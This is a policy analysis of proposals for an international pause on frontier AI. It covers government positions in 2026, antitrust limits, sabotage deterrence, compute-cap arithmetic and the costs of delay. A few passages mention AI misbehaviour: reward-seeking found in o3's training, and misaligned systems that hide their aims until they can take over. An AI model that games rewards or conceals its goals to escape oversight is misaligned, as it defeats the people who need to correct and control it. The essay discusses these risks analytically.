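The United States has the most computing power of any country, and its president is the one who most clearly opposes international control. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, that he wouldn't stifle it, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

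His position has since softened a little. In early November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's lead, the condition Trump seems least willing to accept.

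Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. The new Congress could more easily fund verification research or hold hearings that change what people believe about the risk.

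China hasn't offered to pause either. After Amodei called for companies to slow down, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the official reaction to both requests. An American lead might give American companies more time to be careful, as Amodei hopes, but asking a rival to slow down while trying to cut off its chips gives it good reason to suspect a trick.

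The US and Chinese governments are at least talking. During President Xi's state visit to the United States in late September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 11 November, Russia's state news agency Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on a new round of AI dialogue had begun (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). He said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

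The likely agenda was modest. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring in more countries. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested moving on to what developers must do before they release a system. Even requirements of that kind would fall far short of a limit on training.

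An incident channel could still help a pause indirectly. In the game, whether restraint is stable depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If both governments see the same evidence of AI escaping control, their estimates of the danger may rise together. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without a record of incidents, nobody can learn how the risk develops. IFP also wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

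Many smaller countries want to go further. On 21 September, 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China or Britain.

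At the General Assembly the next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the mood but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement immediately.

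Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons and noted that Cold War rivals had accepted that they needed to manage a shared danger (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). At the same meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that nobody had to depend on a great power. This would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but would also add a competitor to the race and make the best technology harder to control.

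The European Union has more legal power than most of these declarations would create. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the EU can only partly control models that an American company trains in the United States and does not release, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers much of that work.

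Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place to start than a meeting of like-minded countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As described so far, the compact wouldn't halt any AI development.

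In a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, governments and some companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something goes seriously wrong (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

The American public is much more concerned about the pace of AI than its president is. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults think so, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. But people who dislike the pace may not accept inspections, a smaller economy or concessions to China, and these polls didn't ask about those trade-offs. Public concern also varies by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America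 are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous.

### Can companies agree among themselves?

Companies could agree to pause without a treaty, but competition law limits what they can promise one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, a court might well treat that as an agreement to give customers less.

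In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled by agreeing not to restrain one another's research on them. A promise to slow down AI would have a far better motive, but it would still be a promise not to compete in research, and a good motive may not be enough to make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

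Antitrust law still allows some forms of cooperation. A company can slow down on its own, and companies can usually share information about safety incidents if they leave out prices and product plans. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, though a favourable reply wouldn't necessarily stop a private lawsuit. The most reliable solution would be a law from Congress that either sets the limit itself or exempts agreements that meet certain conditions.

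A narrow exemption makes sense because the leading companies could also use a safety agreement to protect their position. Limiting how fast the best models improve would suit companies that already have them. Regulators could reduce this danger by approving the terms and letting outside evaluators, rather than the companies, decide when work may resume.

### Threatening sabotage

If countries can't agree on a pause, fear of sabotage might still restrain them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a rival tried to build AI that could dominate a major power, that power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting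 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Threatening sabotage is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other or sign anything. In the game, a country that puts the risk at 2% expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone and 5 from a shared pause. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 36% chance of successful sabotage is enough to make racing the worse choice. The threat might therefore restrain governments that don't believe AI is dangerous, which a treaty would struggle to do. The threat could also help enforce a treaty after inspectors had found a violation.

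The threat works only if everyone knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI taking over AI research and rapidly improving itself. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this comes too late to be a good red line and is hard to tell apart from ordinary AI research. METR's experience at Anthropic supports him. METR's staff couldn't determine how much progress had sped up even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

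Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government that can't see a rival's progress clearly may miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because it threatens retaliation for an attack nobody could overlook, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve.

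Sabotage might also fail. An attack can destroy a data centre, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and work could continue at other sites. Governments that expected attacks would have reason to bury or scatter their data centres, which would also make later inspections harder. A missile strike on Chinese or American territory could start a war between nuclear powers.

False alarms may be the most serious problem. Suppose one in 20 suspicious sites is hiding a banned project, and spies identify 90% of those but also accuse 5% of the innocent ones. About half of their accusations would then be false. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit an accused site before anyone acted, but a government that relied on sabotage would have to decide whether to attack without the results of an inspection.

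## Would a pause prevent the outcome or only delay it?

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries adopted and kept to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Nobody could then train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. But superintelligence would still be possible, and people would still have strong reasons to build it. The treaty would prevent AI from disempowering humanity only if people used the time to make superintelligence safe, or if they never lifted the ban.

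### How long a cap would hold

Models can keep improving under a fixed cap as long as training methods become more efficient. The time until capped training matches some larger run is:

years = ln(larger run / cap) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use 1,000 times the compute the cap allows. A run that size is about twice the largest Epoch AI lists, Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26, and close to the 1.3 × 10^27 that a LessWrong writer guesses for the biggest 2026 models in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Capped training would match it in 6.3 years if efficiency triples every year, or in 26 years if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Many of this year's frontier models took far less than 10^27 FLOP, so capped training would match those sooner.

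Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. If it took 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, capped training would reach that level in about ten and a half years at the threefold rate. Without a cap, training compute would also grow about fivefold a year, on the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with the threefold rate, that would give developers a 15-fold gain each year, taking them from 10^27 to 10^29 in about 20 months. On these assumptions, the cap would delay superintelligence by almost nine years.

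The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023. Several newer estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that the computing needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and forecast a drop of about 20-fold for the following year. A similar comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a range of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10, but the researchers considered the method quite unreliable.

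Controlled experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025, and found a gain of 1.57 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a gain of 2.1 times a year for models that kept getting bigger. For very small models, they estimated only about a 20-fold gain in roughly a decade, or about 1.3 times a year.

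| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time for capped training to match 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Gundlach and colleagues, very small models | 26 years |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small models | 15 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, growing models | 9 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 years |
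| 20 times | MIRI's forecast for catching up | 2.3 years |

### Gains that need scale

Much of the spread in the table may come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with older and newer methods to see which changes had mattered. Most of the newer methods cut the computing power needed by less than half. The big exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder target that took a larger run. Extrapolating to the typical size of a notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

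By this account, a few inventions produced larger gains each year because developers kept scaling up. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A cap on computing would end that source of growth. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computing could slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because researchers limited to small experiments can't easily spot an idea that works well only at large scale.

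Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as a formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 does not raise capability until T grows too. In such a world, even a huge number of AI researchers couldn't get around a cap. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. Under a cap, researchers would look for methods that work at 10^24 FLOP.

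The 26-year figure is therefore a poor forecast for the treaty. It comes from models trained with 10^16 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the cap, and Epoch AI points out that the larger-scale figures were extrapolated from experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Some evidence also comes from much closer to the cap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and is far better on a broad test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

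One discovery could also undo most of the cap's effect. Tadepalli notes that the changes that helped equally at every scale gave only a 2.6-fold gain in total between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, capped training would need almost 80 years to match 10^27 FLOP. But a single invention that made training at the cap 352 times more efficient would leave only a 2.8-fold gap, which even the slow rate of 1.3-fold a year would close in four years.

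The cap would probably also weaken quickly at first because capped developers would be catching up with models that already exist. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Yet the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Capped developers could also train on the outputs of existing larger models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This help would run out as capped models caught up with the larger ones, and after that only new ideas would raise the frontier.

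The treaty's research bans are meant to slow this down. If they halved the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale, the cap would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3. If existing AI models did enough secret research to double the rate, the cap would last about three years. Patel and Han's results suggest that the bans would be hard to write. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in their experiments and better model designs for only 3.7-fold, and choosing which web pages to keep looks much more like ordinary office work than inventing a new kind of neural network does.

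A cap on training also has little effect on a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a developer could copy them onto a portable drive, so a government that deleted its copy couldn't prove to a rival that no others existed. Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, therefore wants governments to prepare for a halt before they are sure they need one.

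### When somebody else catches up

A pause might cover only one or two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't stop anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These are estimates of the time until someone else reaches today's frontier. Superintelligence might take much longer, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer. The six-month estimate may also be too short, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. But a rival that could take the lead unopposed might attract more money and talent than it does now.

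The second estimate depends heavily on chips. Developers outside the United States and China would have to buy nearly all their advanced chips from companies the two governments could pressure. A determined joint policy could therefore extend a delay of a couple of years, even before other countries signed an agreement.

### Could a pause make things worse?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the open-source group EleutherAI, argued in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause could leave people in more danger than before. Some of her reasons apply to almost any pause, while others apply mainly to a badly designed one.

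One worry is that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Factories would probably keep making AI chips, since people would still use existing models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued through a three-year pause, the world would have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If efficiency also tripled each year, the largest possible training run would be equivalent to one with about 420 times the computing power of today's. Three years without a pause would produce an even larger increase, but it would come one model at a time, so developers could notice problems along the way.

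Governments can avoid the jump by lifting the cap in steps. If they raised it fivefold each year, about the rate at which training compute has been growing, it would take a little over four years to go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That works only while the agreement lasts. A country that left the agreement and had a data centre the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about three weeks, even with the chips running at half their top speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose most of the AI they use now.

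Even the expectation of a ban could make things worse. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips in advance and hide them from inspectors. Registering chips before anyone proposes a ban would reduce this problem and would be useful even if no ban followed.

A pause might also shift research to less careful people. If only cautious companies stop, a less cautious one takes the lead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company or a few, but a weaker one against an enforced international pause. Researchers could still move to a country that refused inspections, but they would need chips there, and Barnett thinks rivals would probably notice if many of the world's top researchers disappeared.

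Belrose was especially concerned about alignment research. Researchers learn a lot by trying their ideas on real models, and Belrose feared that a pause would push them back towards untestable theory. They could still study today's models, which nobody has come close to understanding, but some problems appear only as training goes on. If o3's training had stopped at the early snapshot, for example, researchers would have seen much less of the reward-seeking that OpenAI and Apollo Research found in the late one. A year or two without new models would probably do alignment research little harm, but after ten years researchers might know a great deal about systems that nobody planned to build again.

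Finally, governments could abuse the powers they need to enforce a pause. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use public and having several countries share control.

The less effective the research bans were, the more intrusive the powers would become. If efficiency tripled each year, governments would have to cut the treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to one after two and a half years to keep the same protection, and eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be morally undesirable, and it might not be feasible. Abuse is therefore a bigger worry in a decades-long pause than in a three-year one.

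### What would people do with the time?

Amodei says this was always the question about slowing AI. He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. He wants companies to use the year or two gained by pacing to work on alignment, and the public to use it to decide what to do with the technology.

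AI may now be able to do some of the alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

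These results suggest that a month of delay now is worth more than a month of delay in 2023, but perhaps not many times more. If AI agents did half of alignment research ten times as fast, and people did the other half at their old speed, the research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The share that AI can do may grow, which is an argument for saving some of the delay until models are better at research.

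Scher and colleagues argue that the first AI systems able to do alignment research may not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, while more capable systems could help more but would be riskier to build. The systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get honest work from systems they couldn't trust. The August results don't resolve these concerns, because the agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, and a hidden aim that a model reveals only once it has power is much harder to measure.

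Besides alignment work, Scher and colleagues want governments to use a pause to prepare for mass unemployment and misuse, and to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. They think this would take years even if somebody solved alignment tomorrow. If people lose control gradually, with every AI system doing what its owner asks, then preventing that loss depends on these preparations, and a pause spent entirely on alignment would only delay it.

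### What waiting costs

A pause delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, a pause of several years would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers how a delay would affect people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths. On this view, it can be rational to accept a fairly high risk of disaster, though waiting is still worthwhile while safety is improving quickly.

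Here is a simple case with invented risks. Say that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise end death from disease and old age. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, the share of today's people who can expect to survive after a pause of n years is:

survivors = (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^n) × 0.9925^n

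The survival figure is 80% with no pause and 81.4% with a one-year pause, and it peaks at 86.3% with a ten-year pause. After that, the risk falls so slowly that deaths during the wait outweigh the added safety. With a 30-year pause, the figure is 79%, slightly worse than with no pause.

The best length for a pause depends mostly on how fast the risk falls. If a year of safety research removed only 2% of the risk instead of 10%, even a one-year pause would do more harm than good by this measure. So someone who wants a long pause has to believe either that safety research will keep making good progress for a long time, or that more is at stake than the lives of people alive today.

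Many people do believe the second. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and even a small reduction in risk justifies a long wait. Shapira's definition of doom, which counts the whole of humanity's future, also supports this view. The formula also assumes that a pause would stop all medical progress, although the draft treaty would still allow specialised AI for tasks such as drug design. But the formula also assumes that people would use the time well. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and in many of his cases the best plan is to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

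### A ban without an end date

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. The technology might stop improving before it becomes dangerous, people might ban it, developers might align it, or people might reliably detect and switch off systems that go wrong. Shapira's pause would directly bring about only the ban, which would have to be permanent to prevent disempowerment if none of the other three happened.

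A permanent ban would be very hard to maintain. If a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 22% chance of lasting 50 years. Even if the yearly risk is 1%, that chance is about 60%. Those odds would be good enough for a pause that gives alignment research several decades, but poor for a ban that has to last as long as humanity does.

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could create support for a ban, and that when an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, people who want a ban should work to turn the public's alarm into law. This makes ordinary safety work look less attractive than usual, because preventing small accidents may also prevent the warnings that would persuade people to stop.

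Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is hard to justify letting people come to harm for the sake of a ban that may never happen. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want to make use of accidents and that their proposal does not support causing them. This answers the charge of causing harm but leaves open how much effort to take away from preventing it.

The practical objections are harder to answer. A warning accident has to be frightening enough to change policy without doing irreparable damage, and companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed. There might also be no warning, if a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

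The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far. It was a serious failure that hurt nobody. It helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress, but no government banned anything. Amodei notes that people can easily dismiss the attack because it did little economic damage or because they blame a single company. This suggests that accidents can change what AI companies and some politicians say, but a ban would take something much worse.

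Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use job losses to build support for a ban. Millions of people who had lost their work to AI would be harder to dismiss than one faulty system, and unions could organise them across borders. They suggest that faster automation might even help, because workers would blame themselves if jobs disappeared gradually. They expect automation to arrive before the most dangerous systems, since investors won't keep paying for larger models that earn nothing. But AI companies have raised enormous sums while losing money, and they can use a dangerous model for their own research long before it replaces workers elsewhere.

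Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest over jobs would produce a lasting ban, and they know of few good precedents. The Luddites attacked textile machines in nineteenth-century England but failed to stop their use, and similar protests have usually only caused delays. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that ban puts it at almost no disadvantage in competition with China. Angry American workers have little influence on the Chinese government, and a country that kept developing AI while others stopped could expect its economy to pull ahead. Fast automation would also make AI harder to give up, as more hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on it.

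The reason for a ban also affects what happens during it. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a movement based on job losses might oppose alignment research too, because if that research succeeded, it would bring back the systems that replace workers. If the movement could distinguish alignment research from research that advances those systems, safety work could continue until people were ready to lift the ban. If a ban based on fear of accidents works, the accidents stop, and each new government has less reason to keep paying for inspectors.
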